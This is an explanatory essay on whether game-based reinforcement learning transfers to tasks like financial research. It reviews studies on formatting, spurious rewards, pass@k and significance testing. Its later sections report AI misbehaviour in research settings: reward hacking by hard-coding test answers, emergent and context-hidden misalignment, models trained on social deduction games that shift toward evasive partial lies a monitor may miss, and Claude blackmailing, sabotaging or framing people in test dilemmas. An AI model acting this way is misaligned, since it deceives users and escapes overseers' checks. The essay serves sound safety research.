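A multi-turn game usually leads a model to write more per attempt, but longer reasoning does not always generalize better. *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026), a study from Harvard's Kempner Institute, showed this using PITA, a new set of more than 23 million logical statements, each with a step-by-step proof that it is true or false. One group of models learned to write the proof before answering, and the other learned to answer immediately. Both groups trained on statements with proofs up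 to the median length and were tested on statements with longer proofs.

The researchers compared sets of statements by breadth (the number of distinct statements of a given size) and depth (the number of steps needed to settle one). Models that wrote proofs generally did better than models that answered immediately on broad, shallow sets, especially if they were large. On narrow, deep sets, models that answered immediately did better, by as much as 50 percentage points for a 7-billion-parameter model. Writing proofs reduced ordinary mistakes, but on deep problems the models often failed to finish.

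Tong and colleagues found a similar reversal in a much simpler task, in which a small network has to decide whether one symbol leads to another along a chain. With B separate chains of D symbols each, and a network of width H, they measured these relationships:

| | Answering immediately | Writing out the chain first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on longer distances as B grows | Proportional to 1/B² | Constant |
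| Greatest depth D the network can learn | Proportional to H | Proportional to √H |

Doubling the number of chains cuts the accuracy of the network that answers immediately to a quarter on longer distances, but does not affect the network that writes out the chain. However, to handle chains twice as long, the network that writes out the chain has to be four times as wide, because it has to pick out the relevant symbol from an ever longer text. The network that answers immediately only has to be twice as wide.

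By analogy, the game 1830 is narrow and deep, because each play starts from nearly the same position and runs for many rounds. Financial research is broader and often shallower, because it covers many companies and question types but takes perhaps a dozen steps per question. Training on many short, varied games might therefore transfer to financial research better than training on one long game.

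The analogy is loose. All the PITA models learned by imitation. The tests used longer problems of the same type, so the study does not measure transfer between tasks. The models also received no new information while writing a proof. In a game with tools, the model can use each tool result to notice an error before it affects later steps.

### Predicting transfer before training

Training a model on every possible game to see which one helps would be expensive, so several projects have looked for cheaper ways to choose. *Why is A+B Better Than B?* considers when adding a helper task to training improves performance on a target task. It proposes three conditions:

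- The tasks share sub-skills.
- Together they cover the whole length of the target task.
- The starting model can already solve some of the problems.

Coverage matters because errors compound across steps. If training leaves five steps of a task uncovered and the model succeeds at each 80% of the time, it completes all five only 33% of the time. The paper tests the theory with GPT-2 on two algorithms that share a search procedure, and with GRPO on two related kinds of math problem.

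The railroad game seems to meet the first condition for financial research but not the second, since it doesn't involve finding the right filing or interpreting accounting terms. This suggests training on both the game and finance tasks. According to NerdHeadz, Good Start Labs trained on the game alone in its experiment.

*Reasoning Core* (2026) describes training a very small model, with 360 million parameters, separately on each of 95 tasks from the Reasoning Gym library. The model mastered six tasks and made almost no progress on 45. Tasks on which it finished with a middling score transferred best to a set of difficult reasoning tests. Fully mastering a task did not improve transfer further, perhaps because the mastered tasks had only a narrow range of possible answers.

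Grid and board tasks were weak sources of transfer as a group. Many combine a long description of the board with a very short answer, or require the model to copy out the entire board. Sudoku and a similar puzzle remained weak sources even after the analysis allowed for length. This is discouraging for board games, but the training was supervised and single-turn, and the model was tiny. GlyphBench's larger model improved on other puzzles after multi-turn training on grid games.

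A third approach examines the model's internal activity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes, simple classifiers that predict from this activity whether the model's reasoning will succeed. Researchers trained a probe on each of 25 tasks and tested it on the other 24. For each of two models, the probes did better than chance in 587 of 600 pairings. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, probes for the Llama model averaged 0.71 between tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 between different types. Probes transferred less well between arithmetic and other kinds of reasoning.

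These results suggest that successful reasoning shares some features across tasks, as the general view holds, and shares more between similar tasks, as Thorndike and Woodworth would expect. A designer could in principle use such probes to find games that resemble a target task internally. But the researchers did not train on one task and test on another, so we don't yet know whether a high probe score predicts a high transfer gain.

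### Conditions that favour transfer

Taken together, the evidence supports five conditions, though some are much better established than others.

- The training includes steps that the target task also requires. Working memory training improved other memory tasks but hardly anything else, and DIVE's practice with varied tools helped with finance.
- The model can already do most of the remaining steps. Guru's models gained from outside training in mathematics, code and science but not in logic, simulation or tables. The role of earlier knowledge in this is plausible but untested.
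- The model learns from its own attempts. In the experiments with Qwen3-14B, this preserved abilities that imitation damaged. Imitation can still transfer when the examples are varied enough.
- The training task is neither hopeless nor trivial for the model. The evidence is the correlation in *Reasoning Core*, which comes from one very small model.
- The problems vary enough that memorized answers fail, and the attempts are short enough for the model to finish. PITA supports this for longer versions of the same task, but nobody has shown that it holds between a game and office work.

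## Telling transfer from better formatting, elicitation and chance

Those conditions depend on test scores, and a score can rise after game training for reasons that have little to do with the game. The model may make fewer malformed tool calls, write longer answers, make better use of an ability it already had, or have seen the test questions before. The gain may also be due to chance. Some of these changes are still useful, since a model that makes fewer malformed tool calls answers more questions. But if they explain the gain, cheaper training than a board game would probably produce it too.

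### Better formatting and longer answers

A model's score on a finance test can rise because it makes fewer malformed tool calls, even if it knows no more about finance and reasons no better. Suppose that before training, 60% of its attempts are free of malformed calls and it answers a third of those correctly, for a score of 20%. If training raises the share of clean attempts to 78% and changes nothing else, the score rises to 26%. Publishing the share of clean attempts alongside the score would make this visible.

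Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured a related effect in models that other researchers had trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Test programs usually search a model's text for its answer, and many look first for a typesetting command that draws a box around it. On one question, the untrained Qwen2.5-7B ended with a sentence naming answer B, while the trained version put B in a box. A program that reads only boxes marked the first answer wrong and the second right. Over 500 multiple-choice questions, the measured gain was 30.6 points with that program and 9.8 points when the same outputs were scored by a program that also reads plain sentences.

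On multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models gained an average of 22.5 points when scored by the original programs, but only 4.0 when Lyu read both models' answers in the same way. By this measure, formatting accounted for 82% of the gain, compared with about 2% in a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe. Lyu generated the answers with new prompts, so neither percentage applies directly to published scores. A game study could run the same check using only stored outputs.

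Longer answers are harder to interpret. Training may have taught the model to reason more thoroughly, or it may only have stopped the model from giving up early. Researchers can test this by giving the untrained model the same length limit and telling it to keep working. If it catches up, the game taught persistence that the instruction could have produced without training.

### Random rewards in Qwen models

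Elicitation is training that makes a model use an ability it already had. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO, varying only the reward. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard mathematics test.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
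|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers by coin toss produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. The model cannot have learned any mathematics from the coin toss, which carries no information about which answers are right. The same random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo, two other model families, or made them worse.

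Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to this Qwen model's tendency to write Python code in its reasoning, even though it cannot run the code. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% of the time when they did not. Training with false or random rewards raised the share of answers containing code from 65% to about 90% or more.

Their figures allow a rough check on how much of the gain this habit explains. With code in 65% of answers, the expected score is 0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 = 49.4%, which matches the starting score. With code in 90%, it is 57.6%, a gain of 8.2 points. Even if every answer contained code, the gain would be only 11.5 points, about half the gain from the coin toss. The rest must have come from something else, such as greater accuracy with or without code.

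In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues explain how random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction. Under GRPO, an update gains nothing from shifting a token's probability beyond a limit, often about 20% of its starting value. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, but a token at 90% would reach it only at 108%, which is impossible. Random updates can therefore favour whatever the model already tends to write. Shao and colleagues say that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

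### What later work found

Some of the gain may have come from memory. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports a test in which models received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Shao and colleagues tested their models on the 2025 AIME, a competition whose problems were written after the models' training data ended. On that test, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

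*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes much of Qwen's apparent gain to adapting to the prompt template, since the untrained model already scored about as well without it. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the model's internal layers and proposes that false rewards activate a route for retrieving stored answers.

The mechanism is still in dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) rejects the explanation based on GRPO's limit, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies differ in their prompts, models and settings. Memorized test questions cannot fully explain the gains, because Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, obtained gains from random rewards on newly generated arithmetic problems, using OLMo models.

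Mao and colleagues trained two publicly released versions of one OLMo model on identical responses with identical random rewards, 16 times each. The earlier version came from the end of the model's general training, and the later one from early in a subsequent stage that used more carefully chosen data. When the responses came from the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7. Everything else was the same, so the difference had to come from the models.

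Results varied widely between runs. With responses from the earlier version, the later model gained an average of 4.5 points across 16 runs, but one run took it from 13.5% to 80.0%, so the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average. Someone who trained the model only once could have reported a very large gain or almost none.

### Why this matters for game experiments

Much of the evidence for transfer from games comes from Qwen models, including the work on Snake, self-play, Reasoning Gym and GlyphBench. Gains were sometimes much smaller in other model families, such as Llama in the self-play experiments. *Spurious Rewards* reports a similar pattern, and behaviors specific to Qwen could explain some of the apparent transfer, especially on mathematics tests.

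Better formatting, elicitation and chance probably don't account for all of the gain. Random rewards removed nearly all the gain from Snake, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, found the same with computer-generated logic puzzles. They trained Qwen3-4B on the same puzzles with different rewards, and also by having it imitate correct proofs. The last column averages eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning.

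| Training | New puzzles (%) | Outside tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 | 49.4 |
| Reward for correct answers | 90.3 | 55.7 |
| Reward for format only | 37.4 | 49.4 |
| Random reward | 32.2 | 48.1 |
| Imitation of correct proofs | 97.3 | 24.1 |

Rewarding format or giving random rewards did not help, so the 6.3-point gain depended on rewarding correct answers. Answers grew from about 1,700 to 5,600 tokens with the correctness reward but shrank with the other two, so the skill may have transferred through longer reasoning. The extra text was mostly sound. When the final answer was right, a theorem prover confirmed 94.6% of the statements it checked in the model's reasoning.

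The gain on the outside tests also depended on which puzzles were used. At about 100 training steps, scores had risen by 2.3 points with puzzles that used only "if-then" rules and by 6.3 points with puzzles that also used "and", "not", "or" and "for all". This is good evidence that the content of an environment can affect transfer even when the amount of training is similar.

A starting score that is too low also inflates gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared results in several reinforcement learning papers with other published scores for the same starting models. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since these take almost no effort to add. Models trained on games should meet the same standard.

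### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

An ordinary score cannot show whether a model gained a new ability or became more reliable at an old one. To separate the two, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If the chance of solving a problem on each try is p, then

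pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A hypothetical test has two problems. Before training, the model solves one 30% of the time and the other 2% of the time. After training, it solves the easier one 90% of the time and never solves the harder one.

| Tries (k) | pass@k before training | pass@k after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 4 | 42% | 50% |
| 16 | 64% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

The trained model looks almost three times as good as the starting model when each gets one try, but with 256 tries, the starting model nearly always solves both problems and the trained model solves only one.

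Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem. Lucky guesses could have helped the starting model, so the researchers read the solutions to the hardest word problems in GSM8K. Of the 25 problems each model had answered correctly, the starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 and the trained model for 23. The researchers concluded that reinforcement learning made existing reasoning more reliable without adding new kinds of reasoning, while imitating a stronger model did add some.

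Even if that is right, reliability is valuable because most users want one good answer and can't pick the correct one out of 256. Yue and colleagues studied single-turn problems, and suggest that multi-turn interaction might give a model the new experience it needs to go further.

In multi-turn tasks, however, pass@k is harder to interpret. Suppose a task takes 12 steps and the starting model gets each one right half the time. It completes the task once in 4,096 tries on average, so its pass@256 is about 6%. If training raises the success rate at each step to 90%, the model completes the task 28% of the time and its pass@256 is almost 100%. By this measure the model would seem to have gained a new ability, although training had only made 12 existing ones more reliable. Part of the dispute is about whether a dependable combination of old skills counts as a new one.

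### Replies and the chess experiment

Several replies found that RL can expand a model's ability. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the order and difficulty of the problems, can take a model beyond its starting ability. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 on mathematics and found that usually pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the starting model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

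They also compared the methods the model used. After training, it tried fewer methods per question (2.66 on average, down from 3.24), but 12.7% of its responses used a method found in none of the starting model's 16 responses to that question. This is weak evidence of new methods, because a method the starting model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 responses 44% of the time. A Gemma model trained on the same problems often changed in the opposite direction from Qwen on tasks outside mathematics, so the training data alone did not determine what transferred.

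In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (July 2026), Shen, Li and colleagues used chess to study individual decisions. They trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch on human games, so they knew exactly what was in each model's training data. They then used imitation learning to teach the models to write out possible continuations before moving. Finally, they trained the models with GRPO on chess puzzles, rewarding a model only when it found every move of the solution.

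Pass@1 kept improving during reinforcement learning. Pass@16 barely changed in the larger models and sometimes fell slightly, much as Yue and colleagues would predict. The researchers then tracked how the probability of each move changed:

- On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred.
- On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three.
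- On hard puzzles, it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already preferred.

These opposing changes help explain why pass@1 can rise while pass@16 stays flat, so both sides of the dispute are partly right about this model. But a move with a probability below 5% is not necessarily new to the model, since even a 4% move has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 tries. The experiment also used chess for both training and testing, so it explains how play improved but doesn't show whether the improvement would transfer to other tasks.

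The amount of earlier training strongly predicted the final result. Models that better predicted human moves before reinforcement learning scored higher after it, and models that had seen more games improved faster. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed the same pattern. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) likewise finds real improvements in reasoning only when the model has already learned the basic components. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that skills missing from a model's initial training are hard to add later without training for about as long again.

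A short period of game training is therefore more likely to strengthen or combine existing skills than to create one from nothing. The gains can still be real and useful, but another game or a good prompt might also produce them.

### Could the gain be luck?

If a finance test has 150 questions, a rise from 20% to 26% means 39 correct answers instead of 30. One way to judge the difference is to treat the two results as independent samples. The average success rate is 23%, so the standard error of the difference is

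√(2 × 0.23 × 0.77 ÷ 150) = 0.049, or about 4.9 points

The gain of 6 points is only 1.2 standard errors, which chance would often produce.

But both models answered the same questions, and a paired test uses that information. Suppose the trained model gained 15 questions that the starting model had missed and lost 6 that it had answered correctly. The other 129 questions don't distinguish between the models. If training had no effect, gains and losses would be equally likely, so

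z = (15 − 6) ÷ √(15 + 6) = 1.96

The gain is suggestive, but an exact test gives p of about 0.08, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. This is the probability that 21 fair coin tosses would split 15 to 6 or more unevenly, in either direction. The approximate test puts the result right at the threshold, but the approximation is poor with only 21 changed answers. If questions were gained and lost at the rates seen here, a test would need about 300 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 6 points.

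Testing on many benchmarks makes lucky results more likely. If training has no effect and a company runs eight independent tests, it has a 34% chance of at least one result with p below 0.05. Reporting only the benchmarks where scores improved would hide this risk.

A paired test on one trained model also cannot show whether the same design would work again. Suppose three single-turn runs gain −2, 1 and 4 points, and three multi-turn runs gain 2, 6 and 10. The averages are 1 and 6, but the standard error of the 5-point difference is 2.9, and p is about 0.16. If this uncertainty came from differences between training runs, the researchers would have to train more models, because adding test questions would not remove it.

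### An experiment that would isolate environment design

The comparison of the two versions of 1830 lacked most of these controls. A better experiment would use the same game, starting model and number of training tokens in every run. The model would also face the same decision in every version of the game: it would get a position from 1830 and have to end by choosing one move. Researchers could then vary the interface and the reward separately.

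In the single-turn version, the prompt contains the whole position, while in the multi-turn version the model has to look up share prices, cash and track with tools before it chooses a move. Either version can use one of two rewards. The outcome reward depends on the player's final wealth after a fixed program plays out the rest of the game. The move reward depends on how a strong program rates the chosen move against the alternatives.

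| Training run | Interface | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Single-turn, outcome | Whole position in the prompt | Final wealth |
| Single-turn, move | Whole position in the prompt | Quality of the move |
| Multi-turn, outcome | Lookups with tools | Final wealth |
| Multi-turn, move | Lookups with tools | Quality of the move |
| Random reward | Lookups with tools | Final-wealth rewards, shuffled among attempts |
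| Tool practice | Same tools, used on library records | Correct result |

Shuffling the rewards preserves their size and frequency but breaks their connection to good play. The tool-practice run trains the model to do lookups without any game. Using five seeds for each row would require training 30 models.

All the models would take a finance test of at least 300 questions written after the starting model's training data ended. They would take it in the training harness and again in a second harness with different tool names and formats. The untrained model would also take it with worked examples in its prompt. The researchers would record scores, clean attempts, answer lengths and pass@k, and would choose the main comparison before seeing any results.

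The four game runs with real rewards provide separate estimates of the effects of the interface and the reward. Suppose the two single-turn runs gain 1 point with the outcome reward and 2 with the move reward, and the two multi-turn runs gain 6 and 7. The multi-turn interface would then add an average of 6.5 − 1.5 = 5 points, and the move reward would add an average of 4.5 − 3.5 = 1 point.

| Result on the finance test | What it would show |
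|---|---|
| Multi-turn training wins with both rewards and in both harnesses | The interface affects transfer |
| The reward changes the score but the interface does not | A difference in rewards could explain the original 1830 result |
| Multi-turn training wins with only one reward | The effect depends on the combination |
| Random rewards work as well as real ones | The gain does not depend on good play, so elicitation or formatting is more likely |
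| Tool practice works as well as the game | The game is unnecessary |
| The multi-turn advantage disappears in the second harness | The model learned habits specific to the training harness |
| The untrained model catches up with a better prompt | Training elicited an ability that a prompt could also elicit |
| Runs of one design differ as much as the designs do | The experiment needs more seeds |

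Equal token counts would still give the single-turn model more attempts, so the researchers should also compare saved versions of the models after equal numbers of attempts. They should then repeat the four main runs with a non-Qwen starting model and with a second game to test the strong claim about environment design against the weaker one.

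## Unwanted habits and goals that transfer

A model might learn more from the game 1830 than the financial skills a finance test measures. The game also rewards a president who strips a railway of its assets and leaves another player in charge, and the model could carry that habit over to other tasks. Researchers have looked for such unintended lessons, first in small game-playing networks and later in language models.

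### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

This is goal misgeneralization: an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but applies them to a goal the designer did not intend. To separate it from ordinary incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two probabilities for a trajectory τ:

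p_agt(τ) = probability that a policy pursuing some goal would produce τ

p_dev(τ) = probability that a policy with no goal would produce τ

Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low but p_agt(τ) exceeds p_dev(τ) on average. This definition includes an agent that runs skilfully past the coin but excludes one that gets stuck against the first obstacle.

*CoinRun* (2023) reports a replication in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, since even an agent that ignores the coin will often run into it. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come only from having learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

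When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it much more often, and more random placement helped further. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the coin appeared anywhere in the last 20% of each training level, and the agent then coped with coins placed anywhere. But a maze game needed more variation. An agent trained with cheese near the upper right corner kept heading for that corner unless the cheese had appeared over quite a large area during training.

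An agent can also learn to overvalue a step on the way to the reward. In a game with keys and chests, Langosco and colleagues rewarded the agent only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all. Reward shaping, which rewards such steps directly, could strengthen such habits.

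The environment did not fully determine which goal the agents learned. On the same levels, the part of the agent that chose moves learned to run to the right, while the part that PPO uses to estimate future reward gave its highest estimates beside the end wall. When the researchers let the agent pass through that wall, it ran through in all 114 cases.

These early results come from small networks that learned from pixels and had no instructions. A prompt can state that the goal is the coin, so a language model is less likely to make the same mistake. A similar mistake is still possible when two rules fit the training data equally well. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to imitate replies to users who had proposed answers to arithmetic problems. In the training data, the users were always right and the replies always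 agreed with them, and the model learned to agree even with users who were wrong.

### Reward hacking and the wording of the prompt

The CoinRun agent earns little reward once the coin moves, whereas a model that hacks its reward earns a lot. For example, a coding environment may reward any program that passes the tests, including one that hard-codes the expected answers without solving the problem.

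The immediate result is bad code, but the effects can spread beyond coding. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, describe earlier work in which models trained to write insecure code also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, produced it by training on examples of reward hacking, and even on harmless statements of odd taste, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. According to *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025), dishonesty can appear when as little as 1% of the training examples are bad.

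Those experiments used supervised training. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking in reinforcement learning on coding tasks. One remedy was to state in the prompt that reward hacking was acceptable on those tasks. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has used this technique to train its production models. The Anthropic researchers also found that later training on human feedback could leave a model misaligned in only some contexts.

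The two *Inoculation Prompting* papers isolate the effect of the wording, because supervised training allows researchers to change the prompt and keep every answer the same. Wichers and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model entirely on programs that passed a visible test by containing its answer. In one version of the training data, the prompt asked for code that would work only on that test. When later given ordinary prompts, the model trained with this request hacked less and wrote more correct programs than the model trained without it. With two of the four requests tried, it also wrote more correct programs than it had before training. Unrelated instructions, such as one about avoiding another programming language, worked much less well.

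Tan and colleagues found a similar effect on emergent misalignment. Adding the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the misaligned answers that models later gave without it. When models were trained on insecure code, a line saying that the code often contained subtle errors also worked. A nearly identical line that did not mention errors did not, so the meaning of the prompt mattered.

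Their explanation is that a prompt can make a behaviour less surprising, which leaves less for training to change. They illustrate it with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Suppose that a model chooses between Spanish and English, with probability p of choosing Spanish. Each Spanish training example then raises the model's preference for Spanish by an amount proportional to

1 − p

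If p is 1% under an ordinary prompt, the push is 0.99. If the prompt says that the model always speaks Spanish and p rises to 95%, the push is only 0.05. The capital letters are still unexpected, so training continues to strengthen them. In the experiment, a model trained with this prompt later answered in English, often in capitals.

These results are direct evidence that the framing of a task affects what generalizes. The tasks and answers were the same, so the difference in later behaviour must have come from the prompt. In a training game, the agent harness supplies the prompt, so the prompt's wording is part of the environment's design.

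Reinforcement learning complicates the comparison because the model writes its own attempts. A prompt that permits shortcuts will probably produce more of them, so the training examples change along with the wording. Wichers and colleagues suggest generating attempts with the ordinary prompt and adding the request only when updating the model, but they did not test this. Their method was also sensitive to small changes in wording. Replacing "behave" with "respond" in an instruction to treat the user's solution as correct made it much less effective at preventing undue agreement with users.

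### Habits that ordinary tests miss

A remedy can also hide a habit without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. They then asked the models general questions, such as how to make money quickly, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The figures are percentages of misaligned answers.

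| Model | Insecure code in training | Plain questions | Questions with the Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1 | 43.3 |

The models looked almost entirely safe on the plain questions, even when 90% of their training examples were insecure code. The misalignment returned when the format resembled the training data. Some of it remained even after the researchers trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation.

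Prompts that permit bad behaviour have the same weakness. After training with such a prompt, the models misbehaved when given a similar one, and sometimes when given one with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller when the model learned from its own text or from examples that included reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually has both features, so it may be less affected. As a partial solution for supervised training, *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes keeping a small set of clean examples that show the good behaviour without the bad in varied contexts. This substantially reduced the unwanted behaviour.

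Ordinary conversation is therefore a poor test of whether a model has picked up a bad habit from game training. A model trained on Diplomacy should also be tested on prompts that describe a real negotiation but share features with the game, such as several parties, private messages and a score.

### Does a model that learns to bluff lie elsewhere?

In Diplomacy, a player can gain by betraying an ally. In the Good Start Labs training run, France received the same reward for taking a supply centre from a trusting ally as for taking one from an enemy. A model could learn from this to look for chances to deceive people.

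The way the prompt describes the game might limit how far deception spreads to other tasks. Lying is less surprising when the prompt introduces Diplomacy as a game in which players often mislead each other. If Tan and colleagues are right about surprise, deception learned under this prompt should spread less than deception learned in what looks like a real negotiation. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same game, presented to one as Diplomacy and to the other as a real negotiation.

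The most relevant experiment used other games. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three games in which some players hide their roles. In one of them, Werewolves, villagers try to identify two killers who pretend to be villagers. The model first imitated winning turns by stronger models, then trained with GRPO, with a reward based on whether it won or lost and a penalty for malformed actions. It played on both the honest and the hidden sides.

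The researchers then tested the model on 290 conversations from AI-LieDar, in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a product fault. Another language model played the human and judged the answers.

| Stage of training | Truthful (%) | Partial lie (%) | Outright falsehood (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 15.5 | 22.4 | 62.1 |
| After imitation | 26.2 | 27.2 | 46.6 |
| After 180 GRPO updates | 20.8 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
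| After 240 GRPO updates | 23.9 | 45.3 | 30.8 |

A partial lie conceals something or avoids the question. Reinforcement learning on the games cut outright falsehoods by about 16 points and increased partial lies by 18. Truthful answers did not change significantly, so there was no clear increase in how often the model deceived people.

The same change took place inside the games. Between the end of imitation and update 240, the share of hidden players' speeches that accused someone they knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 40%, while statements they knew to be false fell from 13% to 7%. An accusation is harder to disprove than a false statement about the game, so this is a sensible way to win. An evasive answer to a customer is also harder to disprove than a lie, so it is plausible that the habit carried over. Evasive answers could also be harder for a monitor to catch.

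Winning by deception transferred poorly. After 180 updates, the hidden side's win rate had risen from 51.9% to 74.4% against the training opponent but stayed at 37.5% against a model it had never faced. The honest side's win rate rose by about 16 percentage points against both. The model had learned to coordinate votes in a way that also worked against a new opponent, but its deception seems to have been specific to the opponent it trained against.

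Longer training made the trade-off worse. Between updates 180 and 240, the win rate on three unfamiliar games fell from 54.4% to 44.7%, while partial lies in AI-LieDar continued to rise. The win rate on the training games went up, so a developer who watched only those games would have missed both changes.

The experiment cannot show that playing the hidden side caused the shift towards partial lies. The model also learned to speak more cautiously as an honest player, since in some games a careless clue gives away a secret word, and it sometimes failed to act. A better experiment would train one copy of the model only as a villager and another only as a werewolf, with the same amount of practice. The AI-LieDar results also come from one main training run of one small model.

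*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents optimized only to win became more deceptive, and that deceptive strategies transferred between competitive settings more easily than honest ones. This is a reason to worry about training on games, although competing against other agents differs from answering a user who expects the truth.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues that two earlier systems, a method for hidden-role games and the Liar's Poker agent Solly, cannot deceive anyone outside their games. Both depend on features of those games, such as fixed roles or a short list of legal bids. The argument is convincing for Solly, which can only bid, challenge or rebid. It does not extend to a language model, which uses the same weights to write a message in Diplomacy and an email to a customer.

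A study might also find no transferred deception because the model never learned to deceive in the game. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) reports that rewards based only on winning or losing do not reliably teach models to play hidden-role games. A study that finds no transfer should therefore show that the model became better at lying within the game.

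### Good habits and "Teaching Claude Why"

Developers also want honesty and restraint to transfer. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways Anthropic tried to achieve this. The main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these cases.

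The obvious remedy was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which an assistant behaves well. The researchers compared this with training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice, without taking any action or using tools.

| Supervised training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Similar dilemmas, good actions | 30 million | 15 |
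| Similar dilemmas, good actions with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3 |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1 |

Training on advice about other people's dilemmas worked as well as direct practice that used about 28 times as much text. The quality of the advice was essential. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), misbehaviour rose to 19%.

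Training on dilemmas like those in the test raised the test score but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did best overall in those audits. This is the same problem as a game score that rises without any transfer, but it is more dangerous here because the test no longer detects the behaviour it was designed to reveal.

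One of the experiments changed reinforcement learning environments directly. Most of Anthropic's earlier safety environments were plain conversations. The researchers kept the users' requests the same but added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions. Scores on the dilemmas improved faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. Safety training seems to have carried over better when the setting looked more like the test. The researchers changed the tools and the instructions together, so either could be responsible for the improvement.

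*When Agents Collude* (2026) also found that good behaviour can transfer. General honesty training reduced deception in a simulated insider-trading task that the training did not include.

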